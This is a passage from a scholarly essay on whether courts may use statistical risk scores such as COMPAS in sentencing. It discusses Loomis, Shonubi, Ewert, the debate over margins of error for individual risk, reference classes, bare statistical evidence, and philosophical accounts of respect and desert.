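The Wisconsin court concluded that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight" and used it only to reinforce what he already thought. That is a fairly convincing reason to leave Loomis's sentence alone, since a defendant has a weak complaint about a factor that didn't change the outcome. Loomis's lawyer accepted at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

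It is a much less convincing answer to the objection. After Loomis challenged the score, the judge said for the first time that it had made no difference. That statement is hard to test, perhaps even for the judge. At the original hearing, he had listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. According to Rosenberg's brief, the court of appeals thought he had relied on them.

It is also unclear how much the score confirmed. By Northpointe's account, COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as substance abuse. The judge had already cited Loomis's criminal history and his failures on supervision, so the high score was largely the same record counted again and added little independent support. The judge could still have learned from the score how often people with similar records reoffend, but that is information about other people, which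 Loomis said should not count against him.

The word "determinative" raises a more general difficulty. Suppose a judge is undecided about whether to imprison two men whose crimes, records and circumstances look the same to her. One has a high score and the other a medium one, and she sends only the first to prison. She can truthfully say that the score was one factor among many and that the others would support a prison term on their own. Yet the difference in scores is the reason only one man went to prison. Any factor that is useful to judges will sometimes change a decision, and it is decisive for the people in those cases.

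The court's condition works better if it means that the other reasons must make the sentence fair before the judge looks at the score. The score could then affect only the choice among sentences that were already justified, which is close to limiting retributivism. This would protect a defendant from a punishment that only a forecast could support. It would also partly answer the omission claim, because the judge would have to consider the rest of the person first. It would not answer the respect claim, since a forecast could still lead the judge to choose the heavier of two acceptable sentences. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads *Loomis* more generously, as an attempt to keep moral judgement primary while letting the tool inform it, though he allows that the compromise may not last if judges come to defer to the tools.

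### Other courts

Indiana's supreme court had reached a similar position with fewer misgivings in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), which the Wisconsin court quoted several times. The Indiana court held that scores are not aggravating or mitigating circumstances and must not determine the total length of a sentence. A judge may use them in deciding how the offender will serve the sentence, including whether to suspend all or part of it. A suspended term and a prison term are very different punishments for the offender, so Indiana's distinction between the length of a sentence and how it is served has the same weakness as Wisconsin's.

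Iowa's supreme court left the due process question open in *State v. Guise* and its companion case *State v. Gordon*, both decided in 2018. The defendants had not raised it at sentencing, and the court would not consider it for the first time on direct appeal. The court found that the judges had not abused their discretion by using the risk scores in pre-sentence reports. The rulings gave defence lawyers in Iowa a reason to object at the sentencing hearing.

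In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the prison service's use of five psychological and actuarial tools that it had not shown to work for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his constitutional claims but ruled that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be inaccurate for people like Ewert and had not looked into them. If a study had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, the service could have gone on using them to compare him with other people. *Ewert* concerned decisions in prison; at sentencing, Canadian judges have a separate duty, under *R. v. Gladue*, to consider an Indigenous offender's background.

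German courts come closer to what Loomis wanted. Germany allows preventive detention, which keeps an offender locked up after his sentence ends because he is still dangerous. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that statistical instruments can indicate a person's baseline risk but cannot replace a close examination of the individual case, which an expert must also carry out. A court can therefore use group data but cannot rely on the score alone, even when the only question is what the person will do next. In Wisconsin, a judge must give independent reasons, but these can be about the seriousness of the crime, and nobody has to examine whether the forecast holds for this defendant.

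## Whether a group statistic says anything about one person

Since *Loomis*, Wisconsin has required a notice warning judges that risk scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke, who study violence risk, offered a statistical argument for a similar view. They calculated the margin of error for a single person on two popular instruments and found it so wide that the person's result was "virtually meaningless." If they were right, the inference claim would be true and a judge would have no use for a risk score.

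### The margin of error for one person

Suppose an instrument's developers followed 100 people with similar scores, and 44 of them reoffended. The observed rate is 44 percent, but another 100 people with the same scores would probably have produced a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample. A method for 95 percent intervals should produce a range containing the true rate for about 95 of every 100 samples. Hart, Michie and Cooke used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

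$$\frac{\hat{\theta} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\theta}(1-\hat{\theta})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people in the sample, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With a rate of 0.44 and 100 people, the interval runs from about 35 to 54 percent. With 10,000 people, it runs from about 43 to 45 percent.

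The three researchers calculated a margin of error for one member of the group by keeping the rate at 0.44 and setting *n* to 1, which gave an interval of about 4 to 93 percent. They did this for every score category of the VRAG (the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide) and of Static-99, an instrument for sexual offenders, and the intervals overlapped almost completely. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) write in *Authors' reply* that people use these instruments to make "life-and-death decisions about individuals."

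Critics called the calculation a misuse of the formula. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, pointed out that *n* stands for the number of people whose behaviour produced the rate, which is still 100 when a judge is considering one man. Setting *n* to 1 describes a study of one person that found a reoffending rate of 44 percent, when such a study could find only 0 or 100 percent. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, added that the formula is unreliable for such small samples. If a person's true risk were 20 percent, an interval based on his one outcome would contain that figure only 80 percent of the time.

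The arithmetic also explains why the intervals overlapped. When *n* is 1, the midpoint of each interval is a weighted average, with about a fifth of the weight on the group's observed rate and the rest on 50 percent. A group in which 10 percent reoffended gets an interval from 0 to 83 percent, and a group in which 76 percent reoffended gets one from 12 to 99 percent. The formula would produce overlapping intervals for almost any two groups, even if their rates were very different.

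Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their method with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. For a single deal, they gave the player a 75 percent chance of winning, with an interval from 12 to 99 percent. But a quarter of the deck is diamonds, so the chance is exactly 75 percent. The player can know this without knowing which card will come next. In the same way, a judge could know a group's reoffending rate exactly and still not know what the defendant will do.

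A probability can guide a decision even when the outcome is uncertain. Mossman and Sellke imagine a law that allows confinement above a certain estimated rate. If the threshold were 30 percent, the whole interval from 35 to 54 percent would lie above it, so the uncertainty in the estimate would hardly matter. If the threshold were 40 percent, the true rate might be below it, but they argue that acting on the best estimate of 44 percent would still be sensible. Their argument concerns how to choose well under uncertainty and doesn't establish that confining people on such grounds is just.

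The VRAG's developers also replied to the three researchers. In *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (Harris, Rice and Quinsey, 2008), they argued that precision should be measured by how much a person's score would vary if someone assessed him again. By that measure, they put the chance of an error of more than one category below 5 percent. This is reassuring about the scoring, but a man can be in the right category and still differ from most people in it. Scurich and John also objected to the three researchers' claims in 2012. Imrey and Dawid cite them among writers who take a Bayesian approach, which treats a probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence comes in.

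### What survives of the worry

Some of the criticism of risk scores still holds after these replies. Group rates do have margins of error, which can be large when developers have studied few people. Hart and Cooke later built an instrument from the records of 90 sex offenders, only 16 of whom had a further investigation, charge or conviction. Imrey and Dawid agree that such a sample is too small, but the remedy is a larger sample. Even the VRAG's highest category contained just nine people, all of whom reoffended. Anyone who gives a judge that 100 percent rate should also give the size of the group.

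A larger sample cannot show how much the risk of reoffending varies within a group. Imrey and Dawid imagine two populations, each with a reoffending rate of 60 percent. In one, every person has a 60 percent risk, and chance decides who reoffends. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. A researcher who picks two people at random from either population has a 36 percent chance of finding two reoffenders, a 48 percent chance of finding one, and a 16 percent chance of finding none. The two populations would look the same in samples of any size, as long as the researcher saw only one outcome for each person.

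Researchers could tell the two populations apart by observing the same people repeatedly, because people in the second would do the same thing every time. Doctors can study a patient's migraines this way, but nobody can release the same prisoner repeatedly under the same conditions and count how often he steals.

If 40 people in every 100 were harmless, a perfect investigator could pick them out, but if everyone in the group had the same risk, no investigator could. The difference would matter a great deal to a judge. A judge can't tell from a reoffending rate which kind of group it describes, so the rate doesn't justify saying that every member has the same risk. This doesn't mean that a psychiatrist or a judge should replace the score. Imrey and Dawid argue that if a narrow margin of error for each unique person were essential, courts would have to abandon every method of assessing risk.

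### Two groups for the same man

Hart, Michie and Cooke made a stronger argument in their reply to Harris and colleagues. They quoted Grove and Meehl, whom Harris and colleagues had cited in defence of formulas, as saying that the choice of reference class poses "a real problem, not a fallacious objection."

The young man who stole the power tools belongs to many groups. He is 22 and has one earlier felony conviction, but he also has a job and a small daughter. Suppose a researcher had a file of past offenders with these invented figures:

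| Past offenders | Number | Reoffended | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 with one earlier felony conviction | 400 | 160 | 40% | 35 to 45% |
| Employed parents of young children | 200 | 50 | 25% | 20 to 31% |
| People in both groups | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18 to 57% |

The rates of 40 and 25 percent are both correct, and he belongs to both groups. If the judge would send him home at any risk below 30 percent, whether he goes to prison depends on which group the judge uses. The margins of error don't help the judge choose a group, because each measures only the uncertainty in one group's rate.

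The narrowest group, people who match him on all these facts, has only 20 members in the file, and their rate is too uncertain to be much use. If the researcher also required a stolen set of power tools and two months in a warehouse, the young man might be the only one left. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that a reference class with one member defeats its own purpose because it no longer supports any generalisation.

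A statistical model can estimate the risk for a rare combination of facts by assuming that each fact has a similar effect in other combinations. The estimate then depends partly on that assumption. Two reasonable instruments can classify the same person differently, and there may be no objective reason to prefer one over the other.

The rates are still informative. A judge who knew only the young man's age and record would be wise to use the 40 percent figure rather than guess. But calling the figure "his risk" is misleading, because it suggests a fact about him, like his height. Judges who rely on experience face the same problem when they compare a defendant with others they remember, though they may never say which others.

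Courts meet this difficulty with many kinds of expert evidence, because scientists mostly study groups while courts decide about individuals. David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin analysed it in 2014 as "group-to-individual inference". They distinguished framework evidence, which describes a general pattern, from diagnostic evidence, which concerns whether a particular case fits it. A court can accept the pattern and still ask for separate support for applying it to the defendant. With a risk score, an officer applies the pattern by checking the defendant's age and record, but the result is still a rate for people with that age and record.

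### What an individual probability could mean

The young man might still have a true probability that all these groups only approximate. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers what that probability could be and finds a problem with each answer.

A probability could be a frequency, the rate at which something happens over a long series of trials under identical conditions. This works well enough for coin tosses, but no two offenders are identical in every relevant way. It could also be a propensity, a tendency in the person himself, as arsenic has a tendency to kill. That sounds closer to what a judge wants, but there is little guidance on how to measure a propensity except from frequencies.

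Dawid leans towards a third view, in which a probability expresses the odds at which someone would bet, given what they know. A personal probability can apply to a single event, and this view also explains when to use a group rate. If a judge knows nothing that distinguishes the young man from the other members of a group, she should treat them as interchangeable and use the group's rate for him. Once she learns something relevant about him in particular, she has a reason to depart from that rate.

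Even extensive data about a person may not settle what that person's risk is. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics examination. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other examinations, the rate at which other students fail statistics, or the rate at which he would fail if he took this examination again and again. These can all differ. Even the last, which looks the most personal, is a flawed measure if each failure damages Karl's confidence, because the repeated attempts then change his risk. Dawid sees a parallel in criminal careers, where committing one offence may make the next more likely.

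Dawid then tests a long run of forecasts against what happened, instead of looking for the true probability behind each one. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain will be right on average, but a check of only the odd-numbered days will show that it rained on all of them or none. A good forecaster has to pass every such check that selects forecasts using only the information available when they were made. Dawid reports a mathematical result that if two forecasters with the same information both pass all the checks, their forecasts must get closer and closer together.

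This gives individual forecasts some objectivity, but the agreement appears only in the long run, so it never determines the right number for one person. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass every check. The right forecast also depends on what information the assessor may use. If an assessor knows only a man's VRAG category, the rate for that category is the right forecast for him. An assessor who has more information should generally use it, although more detailed forecasts are harder to test. Dawid therefore thinks that courts might reasonably settle for a few characteristics listed in a statute, and let a defendant argue that the list leaves out something important about his case.

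Dawid rejects judging forecasters by how close they come to the "objective" risks of individuals, because "there are no such things!" On his account, a score can be a sound basis for a forecast about the young man without measuring anything inside him. This defeats the strong form of the inference claim. It also means a judge who has read a good pre-sentence report should not assume the score is still the best forecast.

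### *United States v. Shonubi*

A federal drug case tested whether a court may use group data to decide how much heroin a man had already smuggled. On December 10, 1991, Charles Shonubi flew into New York from Lagos via Amsterdam. A customs inspector grew suspicious of his frequent trips to Nigeria and his inconsistent explanations for them, and Shonubi agreed to an X-ray. In detention he passed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist weighed the heroin in four of them and multiplied the average by 103, for a total of 427.4 grams.

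A jury convicted Shonubi of importing 427.4 grams of heroin and possessing it with intent to distribute. The federal guidelines told judges to also count drugs from related smuggling, even without a conviction for it. Shonubi earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, yet his work records and passport pointed to eight trips in 15 months, with fares of at least $900 each. Judge Jack Weinstein found that he had smuggled heroin every time. Nobody had weighed the seven earlier loads, so Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams. That raised the recommended range from 78 to 97 months to 151 to 188 months, and Weinstein sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

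The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected the multiplication in *United States v. Shonubi* (1993). The judges agreed that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on the earlier trips but found no proof of how much. They required "specific evidence" of the amount, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony, and sent the case back.

Weinstein responded by obtaining records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport during the period of Shonubi's trips. Their average load was 432.1 grams. A government expert had a computer pick seven of these loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. Three-quarters of the totals were above 2,712.6 grams. One of the court's own experts put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, considered what it would take to swallow them, and concluded that couriers improve with practice. Weinstein settled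 on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams for all eight trips. After he added a compulsory increase for Shonubi's lies at trial, the recommended range was the same as before, and he again imposed 151 months.

Shonubi appealed and won again. In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), the Second Circuit held that the records described what 117 other people had done, while the law required specific evidence of what Shonubi had done. It ordered a sentence based on the one load officers had seized, with the increase for lying. Weinstein complied that May and reduced the sentence, as Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997) reported. According to Kotsoglou, Weinstein protested that the rule was "a denigration of the modern evidentiary principles" that let judges weigh any relevant evidence.

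The ruling is weaker support for the inference claim than it first appears. The appeals court conceded that the records of other smugglers "arguably provided some basis for an estimate," and it left open whether judges could use such data alongside specific evidence. The estimate was not far-fetched either. If Shonubi carried heroin on all eight trips, as the court accepted, he needed to average only about 82 grams on the first seven, less than a fifth of his last load, to pass 1,000 grams in total.

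The court mainly wanted a safeguard against the severity of the guidelines, which punished defendants as heavily for conduct that no jury had considered as for conduct they had been convicted of. Kotsoglou similarly sees the demand for specific evidence as a political choice that reflects values such as personal autonomy, not as a scientific finding about what statistics can show.

The data had a reference class problem too. Officers had caught all 117 smugglers, while Shonubi had got through on each of the seven trips in question. If heavier loads are easier to detect, the comparison would exaggerate what he carried. He also belonged to other groups, including toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, most of whom presumably carried no heroin at all. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson gave this kind of worry a memorable title in 2001: *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*

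### What specific evidence adds

Philosophers use an imaginary prison to show what a group rate leaves out. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard, and 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one prisoner standing aside, but nobody can tell who he is. A prisoner chosen at random has a 99 percent probability of being guilty. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, notes that people commonly equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with 90 or 95 percent confidence, yet it seems wrong to convict anyone on this evidence. Legal theorists call it bare statistical evidence because it gives a rate for the group but nothing else to connect a particular member to the crime.

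A higher probability does not always make evidence more acceptable. In another of Gardiner's examples, a taxi hits a woman who cannot see its colour, and a company whose taxis are red owns 75 percent of the taxis in town. Courts would be reluctant to hold the company liable on its market share alone. If the company owned only half the taxis, but the woman said she had seen a red one and tests showed that she identified colours correctly 70 percent of the time, her case would be more persuasive, even though the chance of a mistake would be greater.

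Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the difference is causal, because specific evidence has a suitable causal connection with the fact in dispute. The crime might have caused the evidence, as when a burglar leaves fingerprints. The evidence might describe a cause of the crime, such as a gambling debt that led to a theft. Or both might have the same cause, as when a man in a rage insults a police officer and later attacks a passer-by. Being hit by a red taxi caused the woman to say that the taxi was red, whereas the company's market share would be the same whichever taxi hit her.

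Two cases are awkward for the account. Gardiner describes a man who sees a crowd entering a concert without paying and decides to join in. The large number of gatecrashers helped to cause his offence, but it still seems wrong to find him guilty on that number alone. If a witness honestly names the wrong man, his guilt cannot have caused her testimony, because he isn't guilty, but her testimony still seems to be specific evidence against him.

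Martin Smith instead asks what would need explaining if the evidence were misleading. If one of the prisoners turned out to be innocent despite the 99 percent figure, nothing would need explaining, since one of them had to be innocent. If clear video showed him hitting the guard and he was innocent, someone would have to explain why the video was wrong. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, adopt this test and argue that scores like the one in *Loomis* are bare statistical evidence, which makes them a problem at sentencing as well as at trial. Virginia's form fits this description because only 38 percent of its higher-risk property offenders had a new felony conviction. If the young man had none, nobody would need to explain why.

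Still, forecasting differs from convicting. A jury that convicts one of the prisoners declares that he attacked the guard. A score of 38 percent doesn't mean that the young man will steal again, so it isn't false if he never does. A theft that hasn't happened also can't leave fingerprints. If judges could act only on evidence as good as clear video, they would have to give up almost every forecast, including their own.

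### Generalisations behind testimony

Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that statistics and direct evidence differ less than they appear to, because direct evidence also depends on generalisations. A court believes the woman who saw a red taxi because people usually identify colours correctly in similar light. Her 70 percent accuracy rate comes from past tests, much as a risk score comes from rates among past offenders. If courts convicted 100 people on testimony that was right 99 percent of the time, they could expect to convict one innocent person, just as they would by convicting everyone in the prison yard.

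A judge's impression of a defendant also depends on generalizations about other people. Weinstein watched Shonubi in court and decided that Shonubi had little fear of risk and too much confidence in his own powers. To estimate from this how much heroin Shonubi had carried, Weinstein needed some belief about how much bold smugglers carry. The appeals court accepted that the impression was about Shonubi in particular, but ruled that it was not specific evidence of the amount either.

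The best answer to Schauer accepts all this but notes that the generalisations start from different facts. The woman's testimony starts from her encounter with the taxi. If the taxi had been green, she would probably have said so, and the company's lawyer can ask about the light, the distance and her eyesight. The market share would have been the same either way, and no question about the accident could test it. This is an advantage of testimony, but only evidence about the past can have it, because nothing a judge sees today can depend in this way on whether the young man steals next year.

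Thomson's account also allows specific evidence about the causes of the defendant's behavior. Suppose he stole the tools to pay a debt, and his wages from the warehouse have since paid it off. This is a reason to think he differs from other men with his score, and a judge who ignored it would make a worse forecast. But to know how much lower his risk is, she would need some idea of how often other thieves stop stealing after paying their debts.

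## Respect for the convicted person as a responsible agent

The young man who stole the power tools belongs to a group with a reconviction rate of 38 percent. Suppose that no interview, report or larger file of records could give a better figure for him. The respect claim is that a judge who sent him to prison because of that figure would still wrong him, because he can choose not to steal again.

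### What a conviction changes

Ronald Dworkin's appeal to equal respect does not specify what that respect involves. Jorgensen finds a fuller account in Antony Duff, who argued in 1998 that a responsible citizen decides how to act in the light of his own values, and that belonging to a high-risk group is only part of the setting in which he decides. Duff holds that even if an observer thinks it very likely that the citizen will choose crime, the state must presume him harmless until "by his own criminal conduct he constitutes himself as having such a character." Alec Walen likewise holds that a state must normally presume its autonomous and accountable citizens to be law-abiding.

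This presumption is a rule about how officials may treat people, and it can hold even when the statistical evidence is against it. A police officer who knows that young men in one district are often arrested can still owe each of them the civility due to someone who has done nothing wrong.

Jorgensen doubts that merely predicting a crime insults anyone's autonomy, but thinks that harming a person because of a prediction can. Anyone who does serious harm on purpose should be confident that it is justified, and that confidence should be resilient, meaning that a little more information would be unlikely to overturn it. A judge who knows only a group rate might change her mind on hearing about the warehouse job. This is a good reason to look for more information before imprisoning someone. But it is a point about evidence, and it no longer applies if no further fact about the young man would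 change the forecast.

The larger difficulty is that the young man's two felony convictions defeat Duff's presumption. Jorgensen concludes that if respect required only that presumption, it would not conflict with risk scores at sentencing.

Walen, one of the philosophers Jorgensen quotes for the presumption, accepts something close to that conclusion, since he thinks a person can forfeit the presumption. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011), he defends the "lost status" view, on which a person who commits a crime can lose an immunity that other citizens keep. He argues that long-term preventive detention of some convicted people is consistent with respecting them as autonomous, though he would limit such detention by a notion of proportionality.

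It is less clear how much a person forfeits by stealing some tools. *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (Duff, 2013) bases the presumption of innocence on the trust that citizens owe one another and that the state owes them, and considers how the presumption can apply to convicted offenders and ex-offenders as well as to people awaiting trial. Trust can be partial. For example, an employer who catches a cashier stealing may take her off the till without treating her as a likely arsonist, and may put her back on it some years later.

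The conviction also can't explain why offenders receive different scores. Everyone Virginia's officials score on the larceny form has just been convicted, so all have lost whatever a conviction takes away. The young man and a man of 45 with the same record differ only in age, and neither is at fault for his age. A conviction may entitle the state to ask what an offender will do next, but it doesn't settle which facts the state may use to answer.

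### What it takes to treat someone as an individual

Several philosophers have tried to say what a person is owed besides the presumption, usually starting from the demand that officials treat people as individuals. In 2011, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available.

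On this definition, the judge must consider the young man's job and daughter if his lawyer can tell her about them or a probation officer could report on them at reasonable cost. She must also consider the score, because it is relevant and already in front of her. A judge who refused on principle to read it would fail to treat him as an individual. The definition therefore supports the omission claim but not the respect claim.

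Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, objects that the definition doesn't explain why failing to treat someone as an individual would be wrong. By that definition, a woman who forms a view about a cup in her cupboard without using all the available information has failed to treat the cup as an individual, but no one has grounds for complaint. Something about persons has to explain why the same failure would be wrong in their case.

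Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, finds the explanation in autonomy. People may generalise about one another, on this view, as long as they respect each other as the authors of their own lives. Beeghly quotes two conditions from Eidelson's later statement of the account:

- The character condition: anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of how that person has used his or her autonomy to shape a life, where the evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
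- The agency condition: judgements about a person's choices must not disparage his or her capacity to make them as an autonomous agent.

The larceny form does only moderately well on the character condition. The young man's earlier felony conviction records something he chose to do, as would an offence committed on probation. But the form also counts his age and gender, which he did not choose. He did choose to take a job two months ago, and a judge who relied on the form alone would give that no weight.

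Whether the judge meets the agency condition depends on how she reasons from the score. Beeghly compares two people who expect a woman at a party to pick up a baby. One thinks biology compels women to love babies, which leaves her no say, while the other thinks only that most women would pick up the baby, which leaves her free to be an exception. Similarly, a judge can note that more than a third of men with this score are reconvicted without implying that the young man is bound to steal. If she told him that men like him can't help it, she would disparage his agency, whether or not she had a score.

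Eidelson's conditions do not rule out an accurate forecast. A stricter reading, on which any prediction from group membership disparages a person's agency, would rule it out, but Beeghly thinks that reading is far too broad. A lost child in a supermarket wrongs nobody by looking for someone in uniform, even though she is predicting what a stranger will do from the group the stranger seems to belong to.

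Lippert-Rasmussen's definition has another weakness, which is that it makes respect all or nothing. A judge who overlooked one trivial fact would have failed completely. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, treat respect as a matter of degree. On their measure, someone who forms a belief about a person respects that person's individuality to an appropriate degree if

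$$\sum_{e} O(e)\,C(e) \;>\; \sum_{e'} NO(e')\,\frac{I(y)}{C(e')}$$

The left side covers each piece of evidence *e* that the believer considered. *O(e)* is how strongly it supports the belief, and *C(e)* is how much effort or money it took to obtain. The right side covers each relevant piece *e′* that the believer neglected. *NO(e′)* is how strongly it would have counted against the belief, *C(e′)* is how much effort or money it would have taken to obtain, and *I(y)* is how much the belief will affect the person. Nobody has units for most of these quantities, so the formula is only a guide to what should matter and in which direction.

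The term for impact matters most at sentencing. Liu and Liang imagine a vaccine against a deadly, fast-spreading virus. The vaccine makes a few naturally immune people ill, but testing for immunity first would take so long that many others would die, so skipping the test seems acceptable. If the vaccine killed the immune people, the case for testing would be much stronger, even though the delay would be just as harmful. Prison has a very large impact on the person sent there, while a telephone call to the warehouse takes almost no effort. A judge who doesn't have anyone make the call therefore does badly on this measure, however good the risk score is.

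Liu and Liang also give extra weight to individualised evidence, which they define in an unusual way. They count evidence as individualised if whatever makes it predictive can reasonably be believed to be true of the person. Suppose that 90 percent of Buddhists have a disease, and that John is a Buddhist but his result on a 90 percent reliable medical test is negative. Most people would go by the test. Liu and Liang think this is because the test works through a mechanism in John's own body, whereas the link between the disease and his religion is only a fact about how many Buddhists are ill.

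By that standard, the points on the larceny form are not individualised evidence, even though each answer describes the young man correctly. The commission chose the factors because they correlated with reconviction in its files, not because it had found a mechanism that produces theft. His conviction might count as individualised evidence if it revealed a settled habit of stealing that still influences what he does. But it is hard to name a mechanism of theft as well understood as the one behind a blood test, and Dawid's difficulty about measuring propensities also applies here.

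In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen think that treating someone as an individual depends on using evidence that tracks their agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead them to act. They call this account "agency attunement" and prefer it to one based on respect for autonomy. They describe a man, Mohsen, whose addiction has left him unable to act autonomously. A shop manager rejects his job application because she has watched his erratic behaviour herself. She seems to have treated him as an individual, though he had no autonomy for her to respect.

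Statistical generalisations can pass this test. A father in an emergency room grabs the first person he sees in a white coat, expecting help for his sick son. Being a doctor explains both the coat and the willingness to help, so the generalisation reflects what the person is likely to do and why. If a college official throws away an application because the applicant's name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate, there is no such explanation, because membership of a racial group doesn't by itself explain how anyone will act.

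The young man's earlier theft could be good evidence on this account, depending on how it came about. Munch and Knudsen discuss a student who paints graffiti only when he is with a bad crew, and whom an official wrongly treats as a petty criminal in his own right. If older friends he no longer sees planned the young man's theft, the conviction is weaker evidence of what he will do alone, but the form would give him the same points either way.

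Munch and Knudsen regard failing to treat someone as an individual as a mistake about evidence, which is morally wrong only if some further principle makes it so. A man who learned of a racial stereotype about crime and concluded from it that he would commit a crime would be making this mistake about himself, but it isn't clear that he would be wronging anybody. Beeghly similarly concludes that the complaint always depends on some other ethical objection. "You did not treat me as an individual" may therefore be a true and serious complaint, but the person making it still has to explain what was wrong with the treatment. For the respect claim, the most promising explanations are that the forecast distributes burdens unfairly and that the offender doesn't deserve the extra punishment.

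### Factors within a person's control

Jorgensen develops the explanation from unfair burdens. People accept the costs of criminal law in return for its protection, and the law must be justifiable to each of them separately, not only on average. Crimes by some men under 25 don't weaken another young man's claim against extra punishment. Officials may still make predictions, but only from factors that meet three conditions:

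- Control: people must be able to affect the factor by their own deliberate choices.
- Transparency: people must be able to know that officials use the factor, and roughly how, so that they can avoid it or campaign against it.
- Burdens: if using the factor imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

Virginia's form easily meets the transparency condition because the state publishes it. Age and gender fail the control condition. The young man's earlier conviction more plausibly passes, since he could have avoided it by not stealing, but Jorgensen is wary of any factor that measures past contact with the police, because poor neighbourhoods have more of it. The condition on burdens would require him to gain more from being locked up than he loses. That is hard to believe of a prison term, whose benefit goes mostly to people whose tools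 he might have stolen.

Jorgensen also answers the objection that the form only ever helps defendants. Leniency for low scores goes mainly to people without signs of disadvantage, and once the harshest treatment falls only on people with little political influence, the majority has less reason to care about it. A partial reform can then be worse than none. But this is a prediction about politics, and it would be a poor reason to imprison the man of 45.

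The control condition makes prediction less accurate. COMPAS draws on as many as 137 features, and Jorgensen cites research in which a crude formula with only two, date of birth and number of previous convictions, predicted better. Nobody can control their date of birth. Without age, and without the many social factors that Jorgensen would also exclude, an instrument might predict too poorly to be worth using. Jorgensen accepts this, and suggests that prediction is best used for white-collar crime, where each offence has many victims and most suspects can easily bear some extra scrutiny.

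It is also hard to say which factors a person controls. Sabera points out in *Beyond “Fairness”* that COMPAS includes questions about how often people feel discouraged and whom they associate with. Although these look like matters of choice, someone from a poor district with a bad school is more likely to have friends with arrest records. Employment is also only partly within a person's control, since the young man chose to apply for the warehouse job but needed the employer to hire him.

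### Punishment for desert alone

Sabera's main objection is that Jorgensen assumes the state may add punishment based on a forecast when he asks which factors it may use to do so. Sabera rejects this assumption because of negative retributivism, the view that guilt is necessary for punishment and that nobody may suffer more than they deserve. On this view, even a formula whose factors were all perfectly fair and within the offender's control would be unacceptable, because nobody deserves punishment for a crime they have not committed. Sabera would let governments use algorithms to study the causes of crime and plan policies such as education, but not to decide what happens to a particular offender.

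This is the clearest version of the respect claim because it doesn't depend on any fault in the forecast. It also still holds after a conviction. The young man's conviction settles that he deserves punishment for taking the tools, but he hasn't committed the predicted theft.

Negative retributivism, however, mostly limits how severe a sentence can be. If the young man deserves up to a year in prison, a judge may not give him two, but she may give him probation, and the theory doesn't restrict her reasons for doing so. Sabera even notes that it leaves room for some forward-looking concerns. A defender of Virginia's form could therefore accept the theory and say that the state uses the score only to decide who gets less than the maximum, much as limiting retributivism would allow.

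To rule that out, Sabera needs the further principle that equally blameworthy people should receive equal punishments. This would be a natural addition to Sabera's requirement that worse crimes receive harsher punishments, but it is much more demanding. It would also count against a judge who spared one of two equally guilty burglars because he had a sick child, and many people who dislike risk scores would want her to spare him.

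Preventive detention is a harder case, because many legal systems detain some people for being dangerous, and a critic can ask why that is acceptable if punishing on a forecast is not. Sabera replies that detention can be justified in rare cases of grave danger, provided the suspicion rests on what the person has done rather than on membership of a group. Many such people have already committed a separate offence, such as preparing an armed robbery, and can be punished for that.

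This works for the robber who has bought the masks, but not for a violent offender who has served all of a deserved sentence and is still dangerous. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* observes that detaining him any longer exceeds what desert can justify. Sabera suggests that posing a grave danger can itself be "a form of desert". But if people can deserve detention for being dangerous, then a forecast of danger is evidence of what they deserve, and an accurate risk score would seem relevant after all.

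Sabera takes a firmer line elsewhere, arguing that the state may not incapacitate a convicted person with a high risk of inciting genocide or committing war crimes for what he or she might do, because people can reflect on their harmful inclinations and control them. This position is consistent with the respect claim, but few governments would accept the risk. In *Recidivism and Risk*, Howard argues instead that the state may sometimes restrict the liberty of dangerous offenders even when the threat is not imminent and they have not yet formed any intention to cause harm.

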